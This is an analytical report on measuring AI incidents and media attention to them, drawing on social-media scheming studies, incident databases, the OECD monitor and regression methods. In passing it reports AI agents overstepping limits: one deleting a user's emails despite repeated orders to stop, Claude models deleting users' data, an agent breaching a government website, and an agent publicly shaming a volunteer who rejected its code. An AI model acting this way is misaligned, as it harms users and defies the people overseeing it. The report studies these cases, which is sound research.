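| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 |
| Posts with a score of 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same incident. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then joined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked the larger groups individually. For example, they split one that had combined six separate cases of Claude deleting users' data.

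On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two experts at a weighted kappa of 0.77, about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.70). Most of the incidents were at the lower end of the scale, with 516 scoring exactly 5 and none scoring 9. The only incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used programming library.

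The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times. A rise like this could occur just because people were posting more about AI, so the researchers compared it with two baselines from the same platform and the same days. One was the number of posts left after screening, which shows how much people were posting about apparent scheming, with or without good evidence. It grew from 31,159 to 53,449, or 1.7 times. The other was the number of posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction, such as an angry emoji. It grew from 151,683 to 192,479, or 1.3 times. (An appendix gives 1.39 times for this baseline, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

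More talk about AI accounts for part of the rise in incidents but not all of it. Incidents rose from 0.2% of screened posts to 0.6%, a share that would have stayed the same if people had only been talking more about scheming. In a regression the researchers fitted to the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month before controlling for the two baselines and, going by the published coefficient, by about 27% a month afterwards.

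The baselines adjust for how much people talk about AI, but not for how much they use it. Several widely used agents came out during those five months, including the open-source system OpenClaw in November 2025. More agents doing more work would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as well as before. Users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

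The centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). If the method stayed the same, monthly cases fell by about half between early March and June, then returned to roughly their earlier level.

### From incidents to posts per incident

The study counts how many incidents occurred and came to light. Its deduplication discards, by design, the number of people who posted about each one, so these figures don't measure attention per episode. A rise in incidents is compatible with habituation, growing alarm or no change in reaction.

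Dividing the published totals does not solve this, because the screened posts are not posts about the documented incidents. More than 99% of them fell short of the evidence threshold, and many concerned jokes, ordinary errors or other events. Screened posts per incident fell 65%, from 479 (31,159 ÷ 65) in the first month to 168 (53,449 ÷ 319) in the last, but this only restates the study's main finding that documented incidents grew faster than general discussion.

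The 895 high-scoring posts are each tied to a particular incident, with an average of 1.28 posts per incident. Of these, 112 are about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. The next most popular incident has 11 posts, and without the email case the average is 1.12. These counts leave out everyone who discussed an incident without attaching a screenshot or a link, which probably includes most people who reacted to the famous incidents.

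The design could measure attention with a few changes. The researchers already have a list of incidents selected by evidence rather than popularity. For each incident, an analyst would find the first public post, search for the incident's names and details without requiring an image, and count posts and authors over the next seven days. At one cent per request, post counts for all 698 incidents would cost $6.98. The analyst could then use the study's separate harm rating to compare incidents of similar severity.

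The six cases of Claude deleting data could be compared this way. They happened between 27 December 2025 and 4 March 2026 and involved the same company's models. If complete counts showed that the first case drew hundreds of posts and the sixth only a few, after allowing for what each user lost, that would be some evidence of habituation. The study's data includes only one post for each case, so it shows no trend in either direction.

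Extending the method back to 2023 would be harder because few people then used agents that could delete a database. The analyst would have to include chatbot failures and apply the same scoring rules to both years. Reading another 3.39 million posts at X's current price would also cost about $17,000. The list would contain only incidents that somebody posted about. If users had stopped reporting minor failures by 2025, the missing incidents could hide a decline, as they can in a list built from news reports.

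## Report counts in AI incident trackers

Incident trackers are public databases that provide a ready-made list of AI incidents going back well before 2023. Some also file news articles under each incident. The average number of articles per incident could indicate how much attention incidents received, depending on how articles get into the tracker and when people stop adding them.

### How an article becomes a report

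In the AI Incident Database, a report is one source document, usually a news article, and an incident is the event it describes. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, which asks for the article's address, title, author, dates and full text. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out what an editor checks next:

- Does the article describe a specific event?
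- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system?
- Did someone suffer harm, or nearly suffer it?
- Does the database already have this event?

If the event is already in the tracker, the editor files the article under the existing incident. If not, the editor creates an incident with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the systems and parties involved. An article about a later lawsuit over the same event counts as another report on the existing incident.

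The database requires harm, which excludes many embarrassing failures. The guide gives the example of a chatbot's wrong answer, which is usually not an incident if nobody relies on it. Google's advice to put glue on pizza might not count unless somebody followed it. But the database accepts deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster cloning a voice, even though the AI system did what its user wanted.

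The rules also change over time. The AI Incident Database calls its criteria adaptive and refers to a "growing rule set". Under the guide's second version, from October 2026, editors may list a whole campaign as one incident and list some of its parts separately. If editors split up older cases this way, the number of incidents would rise without any new events, and the average number of articles per incident could fall.

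AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public, mostly drawn from news and trade media, and editors review them. The trackers' definitions of incidents and harms conflict, as CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* points out, so an analyst can't compare a 2023 count from one tracker with a 2025 count from another.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database along five taxonomies, rather than collecting its own reports, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). A pilot study compared eight models with expert reviewers. Better classification helps an analyst find relevant cases, but it can't add cases missing from the database.

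### What the yearly totals count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Each incident counts once, whether it drew 50 articles or one, so the totals do not measure media attention, either per incident or overall. They show how many incidents were noticed, reported and added to the database.

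The totals for past years keep growing, as Stanford HAI notes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. At least 37 of them date from 2025, compared with four from 2024 and three from 2023. Those 37 equal about a tenth of Stanford HAI's total for 2025.

Even well-known cases can enter the database late. The same batch includes what appears to be the OpenClaw email case that dominated the high-scoring posts in *Scheming in the wild*. It happened on 23 February 2026, more than two months before it was added.

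Editors have had two more years to add incidents from 2023 than incidents from 2025. An analyst could make a fairer comparison with the dated copies that the database publishes, taking the 2023 incidents from a March 2024 copy and the 2025 incidents from a March 2026 copy. Editors would then have had about three months after the end of each year to add its incidents, although they may have worked faster in one period than in the other.

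Editors' interests also affect which cases enter the database. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had seen reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backward through local coverage to find earlier cases. The roundup warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Atherton earlier counted 101 incidents added between August and October 2025, and searches like the one for Kosovo may explain part of the increase to 148.

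Many of these incidents are also not episodes of AI misbehavior in the sense used here. The roundup sorts the 148 as follows.

| Type of incident | Added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal, journalistic and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual imagery | 12 |
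| Other privacy, identity and reputation cases | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or similar risks | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and automated institutional decisions | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Scams, influence operations and sexual imagery make up 64 of the 148, or 43%. In most of these cases, a person deliberately used AI to cause harm. Booth reported that malicious use had grown to eight times its 2022 level, the largest increase of any category in the database. He also reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The yearly total could therefore rise sharply even if chatbots misbehaved no more often than before.

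### Why reports per incident do not measure attention

The number of reports per incident looks more promising. *From Incidents to Insights* analyzed the March 2025 copy of the database, in which incidents averaged about five reports each. The original idea was that many people would submit articles, so the count would indicate how much interest an incident had attracted.

The researchers found that a single prolific submitter often adds many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter told them informally that the search for articles ended when further ones added nothing new or interesting, or when time ran out. The researchers therefore did not treat the number of reports as a key factor in their analysis.

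A submitter who stops adding articles once they become repetitive will undercount the biggest stories most, because those produce the most repetition. Suppose one chatbot scandal drew 400 articles in 2023 and a similar one drew 100 in 2025. If the facts were equally simple, a submitter might stop after 15 articles each time, and the database would show no decline. If both scandals had instead drawn the same number of articles, but the submitter was busier in 2025 and stopped after five, the database would show a fall of two thirds.

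Report counts still contain some information. Three incidents had far more tagged responses than the others: fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, articles in Sports Illustrated by allegedly fake authors, and the Gemini images. They also had many more reports, which the researchers attribute to public controversy. An incident with 50 reports was almost certainly a big story, but the difference between five and ten reports may reflect only how much time a volunteer spent adding them.

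Ignoring this can easily produce an apparent collapse in attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* lists 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports as of 13 October 2025. Subtracting the March figures leaves 238 new incidents and 557 new reports.

| Copy of the database | Incidents | Reports | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | 962 | 4,743 | 4.9 |
| 13 October 2025 | 1,200 | 5,300 | 4.4 |
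| Added in between | 238 | 557 | 2.3 |

Even if the October totals are rounded, the newer incidents had fewer than half as many reports on average. One possible reason is declining press interest. Another is that follow-up articles on the newer incidents had had less time to appear. Editors may also have spent less time on each case as the number of cases grew.

The average number of reports per incident also depends on the mix of incidents. In the same paper, 75 driverless-car incidents had 565 reports, or 7.5 each, and 296 deepfake incidents had 1,114, or 3.8 each. According to Booth, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined since 2023. As deepfakes make up more of the database, the average can fall even if coverage of a typical crash and a typical deepfake stays the same.

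### How the OECD monitor finds incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, takes people out of most of this process. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search the news every day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event".
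2. The monitor retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
3. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) or unrelated.
4. The same models then classify each article separately. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and the monitor drops it if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
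5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another language model, o3-mini, decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

This process doesn't depend on a volunteer's free time, and it covers far more news than the AI Incident Database. But the number of entries it produces is unclear. The OECD's description gives two different figures for incidents and hazards combined, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. Stanford HAI, which charted only incidents, reports a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, or about 11 a day. A total from the monitor is therefore ambiguous without a note on whether it includes hazards.

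The process above replaced an earlier method in November 2024, in the middle of the period under study. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method, which used a text classifier to check whether each sentence described an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system. The developers trained the classifier on 766 sentences about AI incidents and 996 similar sentences about other matters. In tests it reached 89% precision and 90% recall.

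The old definition was also broader. It covered unexpected or unintended events in which an AI system deviated from its expected performance. The new one requires actual or plausible harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, so it may exclude events that the old one could have counted, such as a chatbot error that only embarrassed the chatbot's developer.

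The OECD is applying the new method to older entries to make them consistent with newer ones. Until it finishes, the number of incidents for 2023 depends on when an analyst downloads the data. If the OECD rechecks only the entries that the old classifier accepted, events that the classifier missed will still be missing.

Suppose 2023 and 2025 each had 100 real incidents, and the old classifier and the new method each detect 90% of the real incidents they check. For 2025, the monitor uses only the new method and lists 90. For 2023, the old classifier found 90, and the new method keeps 90% of those, or 81. The change in software alone makes incidents appear to rise by 11%.

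The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, a period the OECD chose to capture the peak of media coverage. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Comparing summaries in the last step should catch some of these duplicates, but evidently not all.

This could have happened with GPT-4o's flattery. If the monitor first recorded the event on 27 April 2025, it stopped adding articles on 1 May, a day before OpenAI published its long explanation. Coverage of the explanation could then have become a new entry.

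Splitting a long-running story into separate entries makes it look like several weaker ones. Suppose two episodes draw 100 articles each. The first gets all of them within four days, while the second gets 60 in the first four days and 40 in the following week. The monitor could show one entry with 100 articles for the first episode and two entries averaging 50 for the second. An analyst would see more incidents and less attention to each, even though both episodes drew the same number of articles.

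Analysts can merge such entries by hand, or count only the first four days of each episode in both years. The OECD's account of the older method mentions no four-day limit, so the numbers of articles per entry before and after November 2024 may not be comparable.

The language models also include events that few people would call AI misbehavior. On 29 June 2026, the OECD's monitor listed a system that analyzes video from several swimming pools in the German state of Hesse and alerts lifeguards when a swimmer may be in danger. There had been no emergencies or malfunctions. The monitor labeled the system a hazard, with the machine-written explanation that it "could plausibly lead to preventing harm or, if it failed, could lead to harm".

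That reasoning would make almost any safety device a hazard. Of 16 entries dated 28 or 29 June, eight were labeled hazards, and none involved a chatbot or an AI agent acting against its maker's wishes. Other hazards from those two days included a student app that identifies areas at risk of forest fires, a South Korean city's plan for a disaster map, and a warning about a bubble in AI investment. Entries labeled as incidents can also rest on weak evidence. In July 2026, the OECD's monitor counted a case of job losses as an incident while describing the information as "unverified and anonymous".

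The labels may have changed again since the lifeguard entry. An explanation that the OECD's monitor generated around mid-July mentions a category called "Beneficial Use", for AI that counters outside harms without causing new ones. The lifeguard system seems to belong there. If the monitor now removes such cases, its later counts will be lower for a reason unrelated to AI or the press.

### A check against driverless-car collisions

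For most kinds of AI failure, nobody knows the true number of incidents, so a tracker's counts can't be checked against it. Driverless cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these mandatory reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month.

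The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the official record had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the series to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, at two months, which was still not statistically significant.

The paper describes the comparison as covering 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span 74 months. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because a correlation of 0.123 is too small to distinguish from zero with either 74 or 85 months of data.

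The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. They did this once with the database and once with the official reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

or almost no agreement beyond chance. The official record also showed abrupt changes in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 that did not appear in the database.

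Differences in scope may explain part of the mismatch. The database includes some incidents outside California, as well as Tesla crashes in which a human was supposed to be supervising the car. The researchers excluded both when they later examined how experts might interpret the data. Still, the result is strong evidence that the number of driverless-car incidents in the database is a poor guide to the number of collisions. Official reporting of other failures is even more limited, so there is little reason to expect the database to track them better.

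The result doesn't show whether the database's counts follow press attention. The counts could diverge from the number of collisions because journalists cover only striking crashes, in which case the counts might still follow press interest closely. They could also diverge because editors added cases when they had time, in which case the counts wouldn't follow press interest either. To find out, an analyst would have to compare the database with a monthly count of articles about driverless-car crashes. Even a close match wouldn't show how much coverage each incident received.

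California's reports could support a more direct test. They list collisions whether or not a journalist noticed, so an analyst could search a news archive for each one and calculate the share that was covered. If newspapers covered 20 of 100 minor collisions in 2023 and 10 of 100 similar ones in 2025, that would be evidence of declining interest in driverless-car accidents, though it would show little about interest in chatbots.

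### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

When AI is prominent in the news, journalists look for more failures and readers submit more articles, so incident counts rise even if AI systems fail no more often. Counts fall behind the true number when failures become routine, because journalists and submitters pass over cases they would once have reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes both biases in the AI Incident Database. It suggests that underreporting heavily dominates, but measures neither bias.

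Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Chen and colleagues found a large increase in reports related to ChatGPT in 2023, soon after its release. The insurance proposal, however, found that incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled in the database between 2023 and 2025, while businesses' annual spending on access to such models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar spent fell by more than 90%.

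The proposal combined this comparison with several others and concluded that AI is probably becoming more reliable per use. But if underreporting has grown as much as the proposal suggests, some of the apparent improvement comes from unrecorded failures. Spending is also an imperfect measure of use, and many of the incidents involved consumers, not businesses.

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

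recorded incidents = failures × share that journalists cover × share of covered cases that reach the database.

The recorded total for 2025 was 1.55 times the total for 2024. If failures tripled over that period, the share that ended up in the database fell by about half (1.55 ÷ 3 = 0.52), which would fit habituation. If the number of failures stayed the same, that share rose by 55%, which would suggest the opposite. Because both cases produce the same totals, a rise or fall in recorded incidents is not, by itself, evidence for or against habituation.

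The biases also affect different cases. Greater prominence probably brings in more minor failures, while familiarity keeps out repeats of known ones. The 2025 list could therefore contain more trivial cases of new kinds and fewer serious cases of old kinds than the 2023 list. Comparing all entries from both years would then mean comparing different kinds of incidents.

### Using trackers to find episodes

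Trackers are most useful for correcting the lists made from memory that exaggerate a decline. They contain cases that most people have forgotten, with short descriptions and links to articles. An analyst can collect every candidate episode from 2023 and 2025, apply a written inclusion rule, and look up when each behavior first became public. Severity labels can help with sorting but need checking. The analyst should not use the number of reports or articles in the tracker to select episodes, because that would again be choosing them by how much coverage they received.

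Using several trackers gives a fuller list and a rough estimate of how many episodes are missing. Suppose the AI Incident Database has 40 qualifying chatbot episodes for one year, AIAAIC has 30, and 20 appear in both, for a combined list of 50. The AI Incident Database then includes two thirds of AIAAIC's episodes. If the two trackers collect cases independently, it would include about two thirds of all episodes, so the true number would be about 40 ÷ (2 ÷ 3) = 60.

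Both trackers rely on the news and are likely to find the same famous cases, so the true number of episodes is probably higher than the estimate. The calculation is still worth doing for each year. If the combined list seems to contain 80% of episodes in 2023 but only 50% in 2025, the missing ones are probably minor, and the average coverage of the listed episodes will be too high in 2025. The analyst can then search local news, court records and system cards for more 2025 cases before counting any articles.

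## Adjusting for growth in AI news and faster news cycles

If an AI failure in 2023 and a similar one in 2025 each drew 100 articles, editors may still have reacted differently, because they may have published far more about AI in 2025. Stories of every kind may also have faded faster by then. An analyst can adjust for the growth of AI news by dividing the number of articles about each failure by the total number of AI articles in the same period, and can check for a general speed-up by comparing how quickly coverage of AI failures and other recurring stories faded.

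### Four denominators

| Denominator | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All news in the same outlets | Did the episode fill a smaller part of everything they published? | Elections and wars inflate it |
| All AI news | Did the episode fill a smaller part of their AI coverage? | Product and business news inflate it |
| News about the company involved | How much of the company's coverage was about the failure? | Companies differ in how much other news they make |
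| AI use | How much harm or coverage was there per user, mile or conversation? | It measures risk better than interest |

Dividing the number of articles about AI misbehavior by the total number of news articles corrects for changes in the outlets and the database. If a panel of newspapers published 20% fewer articles in 2025 than in 2023, an episode might get 20% fewer articles even if editors found it just as interesting, but its share of all news would stay the same.

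Dividing by all news about the company involved works best for comparing failures at the same company, such as Google's Gemini images and its AI Overviews three months later. It can mislead when the companies differ. Suppose a failure at Google accounts for 500 of the week's 10,000 articles about Google, and a later failure at OpenAI accounts for 200 of 2,000 articles about OpenAI. Coverage of the failures fell by 60%, but its share of company news doubled from 5% to 10%, because Google also gets coverage for its phones, advertising and court cases.

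AI use is the right denominator for measuring risk. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, to distinguish a system that became more dangerous from one that more people used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies this to driverless cars in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents hardly changed, while incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Chance could easily explain that decline (p = 0.274), but the rate does measure how often the cars fail for the distance they drive.

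The number of articles per user doesn't measure how strongly anyone reacts. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, so if every episode in that period had drawn 100 articles, articles per user would still have fallen by 83%. Editors have no reason to write six times as much about a failure because six times as many people use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues also note that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use do not exist or are not public.

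### Checking the share against the counts

All AI news is the most relevant of the four for habituation. But if misbehavior stories make up a falling share of it, editors may have lost interest in failures, or they may have added stories about products and profits. The invented figures below compare one episode in 2023 with three possible versions of 2025, using the same outlets.

| Case (invented figures) | Articles about the episode | All AI articles that year | Share |
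|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 2025, more AI news | 100 | 40,000 | 0.25% |
| 2025, less coverage of the failure | 50 | 20,000 | 0.25% |
| 2025, less AI news of every kind | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

The share halves in two of the three cases, but coverage of the failure falls in only one of them. In the third case, coverage of the failure halves but the share stays the same. The share alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the absolute counts belong beside it.

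Even together, the two numbers don't show whether the extra AI news came from reporters who could also have covered the failure. The analyst can get an idea by reading a random sample of, say, 200 AI articles from each year and sorting them into products, business, policy, failures and other subjects. If the growth was mostly in business news, it gives little reason to expect more articles about a chatbot's threats.

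### The OECD's share of AI events

The OECD publishes AI incidents as a share of all AI news in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, but it has described the trend in two ways. On the monitor's page, the OECD says this share has "gone down". In a January 2026 conference presentation, it said the number of incidents was rising but their rate relative to all AI events was stable (OECD, 2026).

A slight decline could fit both descriptions. The descriptions may also cover different things, since the page's chart includes hazards and the presentation's finding refers to incidents. The change of method in November 2024 could also explain the difference. The OECD's older definition of an incident was broader, so entries it had not yet reclassified could have made the early share too high and produced a decline that later disappeared.

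Incidents are also a very small share of AI events. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that the monitor added about 330 incidents a month in 2025, close to the six-month average of 326 that Stanford HAI gives for the period up to January 2026. The OECD's software analyzes about 1,000 AI events a day, or 30,000 a month, so incidents make up roughly 1.1% of them. The share therefore depends largely on how many other events there are. Small errors also matter, because if the language models wrongly accept one in every 1,000 unrelated events, they add about one false incident a day to a true total of about 11.

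More importantly for habituation, the OECD counts each event once, whether it drew three articles or 300. Suppose the monitor found 10 failures among 1,000 AI events in 2023 and 30 among 3,000 in 2025. If newspapers wrote 100 articles about each failure in 2023 and 20 about each in 2025, attention per episode fell by 80% while the share of failures stayed at 1%. The share can also fall because other AI news grew faster, even if the reaction to each failure didn't change. A stable or falling share is therefore not evidence about attention per episode.

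Much of the numerator has little to do with AI misbehavior. Of the ten entries that the OECD's monitor dated 10 November 2026, only one involved an AI system acting on its own against its makers' wishes. That entry reported that Australia would create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June, so the monitor was counting a political reaction to a failure five months earlier.

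The OECD's February 2026 working paper instead looks at each theme's share of the reports in the monitor. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some themes' shares grew, some shrank, and some themes came and went. Because the shares add up to 100%, one theme's share can fall simply because others grew. If chatbot failures rose from 30 of 100 reports to 60 of 300, their number doubled while their share fell from 30% to 20%. Comparing only two years is also risky for themes that come and go, because a peak in the first year and a lull in the second would look like a lasting decline.

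### How the definition of AI news changes the result

The overall volume of AI news rises and falls. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission and Parliament, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream online media worldwide from January 2022 to July 2025. Coverage stayed below 1,000 articles a month throughout 2022 and had grown twelvefold by June 2023. It peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025.

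By this measure, AI news did not grow steadily over the period. If "nearly halved" refers to the January 2024 peak, an episode with 100 articles in March 2025 would have had almost twice the share of one with 100 articles in January 2024. A rise in share between those dates would therefore be weak evidence of greater interest in failures.

Business news contributed much to the peak in January 2024, when the main topics included predictions for the year, Samsung's use of Google's AI in its new phones, and Microsoft overtaking Apple as the world's most valuable company. Over the whole period, software rated fewer than 30% of the mainstream articles as negative. In a test on news headlines, the software had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.77 for negative ones. Correcting for those errors in the same way as for article counts puts the negative share at about a third at most (30% × 0.86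 ÷ 0.77). Most of this denominator therefore consists of articles whose number would not be expected to rise or fall with interest in failures.

The search terms may also explain part of the decline. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues searched only the title and roughly the first 300 characters of each article for phrases such as "generative AI" and "large language model" in 32 languages. They did not search for chatbot names. If journalists began writing "AI" or "ChatGPT" instead of "generative AI", the count would fall even if they covered the subject just as often.

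The search terms would also miss many articles about failures. A report headlined "Grok praises Hitler" would not match unless one of the phrases appeared near the top. The main topics listed for July 2025 include Netflix's first use of generative AI for visual effects but not Grok's antisemitic posts. This selection may reflect the search terms more than the news. If an analyst found 500 articles with the word "Grok" and divided them by this total, the denominator would exclude many of the 500. The articles about an episode need to be a subset of the AI articles, so the same test of relevance must apply to both.

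A much broader search creates the opposite problem. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, examined every web page that 900 American adults visited on tracked devices in March 2025, about 2.5 million visits. It searched anywhere on each page for AI-related terms, including the names of chatbots and companies but also "algorithm", "predictive analytics" and "NVIDIA", the chip maker.

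About half of the participants (52%) visited at least one news page with an AI term, but only 8% visited one that discussed AI in any depth. On most of the other pages, the term appeared in passing, for example in a stock market story that briefly named an AI company or in a sidebar headline. These are percentages of people, so they don't measure the proportion of articles with an AI term that are about AI. Across all websites, 7% of visits were to pages with an AI term. Fewer than 0.05% were to pages that focused on AI, which is less than 1% of the visits to pages with a term. The pages with a term include shopping sites and Facebook pages with a link to Meta's chatbot, so the proportion for news is probably higher.

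Even the 8% may be too high. The software that separated in-depth pages from passing mentions had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of 0.72, so more than a quarter of the pages it accepted in a test mentioned AI only in passing. Some in-depth pages also covered topics other than AI failures. One participant read about a man who filed a complaint because a chatbot had falsely called him a criminal, while another read a stock market article that discussed Nvidia's processors.

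If passing mentions of AI become more common, they can exaggerate a fall in the share of AI news that is about misbehavior. In the following invented example, an episode draws 100 articles in each year.

| Denominator (invented figures) | 2023 | 2025 | Change in the episode's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1% to 0.25%, down 75% |
| Articles mainly about AI | 5,000 | 8,000 | 2% to 1.25%, down 38% |

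Half of the apparent decline in the first row comes from articles that mention AI only in passing. An analyst should therefore count only articles mainly about AI, and check a sample from each year to see whether the search finds them equally well across years.

A large new dataset may make this easier. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) started with 674 million news articles from 2022 to 2025, collected by the open web archive Common Crawl. They extracted each article's most important keywords and kept the article if at least one was on a list of more than 100 AI terms. This should exclude many passing mentions without requiring the term to be in the headline. A language model then picked out articles that described a specific AI incident rather than general debate about AI risks, and other software grouped those about the same incident. The collection can thus supply both the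 incident articles for the numerator and the AI articles for the denominator.

The full dataset would be a bad basis for comparing years because its sources cover different periods. Besides Common Crawl, it includes one source with 8.8 million Chinese articles from 2023 alone and another with almost three million negative articles about AI in China from October 2023 to December 2025. Chinese incidents would seem to attract more attention late in 2023 just because the second source starts then. An analyst can avoid this by using only the Common Crawl articles.

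The grouping of articles about famous incidents also needs checking. To find articles about the same incident, the software compares each article with up to 300 others, the 150 with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar event details. Zhang and colleagues considered 150 generous because incidents in the older trackers rarely had more than 40 to 50 reports. But volunteers often stop adding reports to those trackers early, and a story like Bing's threats could draw many hundreds of articles. If the software splits such a story into several incidents, each will seem to have received less attention than the story did as a whole.

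### Strict proportionality or an estimated effect

Dividing by AI news assumes that coverage of an episode would have grown in strict proportion to AI news if editors' interest had stayed the same. A regression can either keep that assumption or estimate the relationship from the data. In simplified form, it is

log(expected articles) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × log(AI news).

The coefficient *b* is the yearly change after allowing for AI news. Entering AI news as an offset fixes *c* at 1, which has the same effect as dividing by AI news. Otherwise the regression estimates *c*.

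If attention per episode fell from 100 articles in 2023 to 80 in 2025 while AI news quadrupled, any conclusion about editors' interest would depend entirely on *c*.

| *c* | Effect of four times as much AI news | Expected articles in 2025 with equal interest | Implied change in interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (offset) | Coverage quadruples | 400 | Down 80% |
| 0.5 | Coverage doubles | 200 | Down 60% |
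| 0 | No effect | 100 | Down 20% |
| −0.5 | Coverage halves | 50 | Up 60% |

A negative *c* means that other AI stories crowd out coverage of failures, which is plausible for a front page or a technology section with limited space. In this example, a value of −0.16 would explain the whole decline, because 100 × 4^(−0.16) is about 80. An offset fixes *c* at 1, which assumes there is no crowding out and, when AI news has grown, produces a larger decline than any smaller *c* would. It should be one of three versions of the result, alongside one that leaves out AI news and one that estimates *c*.

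Estimating *c* is difficult if AI news rises every year. If the analyst has only the average coverage per episode and the volume of AI news for 2023, 2024 and 2025, the regression has three unknowns and three data points, so it can fit the data perfectly and leave no way to estimate its error. Adding more episodes doesn't help much if every episode in a year gets the same yearly figure for AI news. The analyst still can't tell whether coverage changed because editors had seen more failures or because they had more AI stories to choose from.

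Weekly figures allow comparisons within each year. Crowding is suggested if episodes in busy weeks for AI news drew less coverage than comparable episodes in quiet weeks of the same year. The counts by Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues are useful because they rise and then fall, which makes them easier to separate from the passage of time than counts that only rise. But a large episode also creates AI news. In the week of Grok's antisemitic posts, articles about the posts would have raised the total and made *c* look positive. The analyst should measure AI news in the four weeks before each episode, or subtract the episode's own articles.

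Differences between outlets can also help estimate *c*. Suppose one newspaper quadrupled its AI coverage between 2023 and 2025, and its articles per episode rose from 10 to 16. Another published the same amount about AI in both years, and its articles per episode fell from 10 to 8. The second newspaper's figures suggest a 20% decline unrelated to the volume of AI news. Without the growth in its AI coverage, the first newspaper would have published 8 articles per episode in 2025, so the growth doubled its articles per episode. Since 4^0.5 = 2, *c* is 0.5. This assumes that the two newspapers would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the first expanded its AI coverage because its editors were worried about AI, it would probably have published more about failures anyway.

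*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses both an offset and an estimated effect in its model of deepfake incidents. The model covers 103 months, from March 2017 to September 2025. Its formula is

log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b*₁ × time + *b*₂ × time² + *b*₃ × search interest + log(exposure).

Exposure represents how widely available deepfake software was. The researchers based it on the number of users who had starred eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and they halved the weight of the stars every 24 months to allow for outdated tools. They entered this index in the regression as an offset. Search interest is the Google Trends index for "deepfake", and they estimated its effect in the regression.

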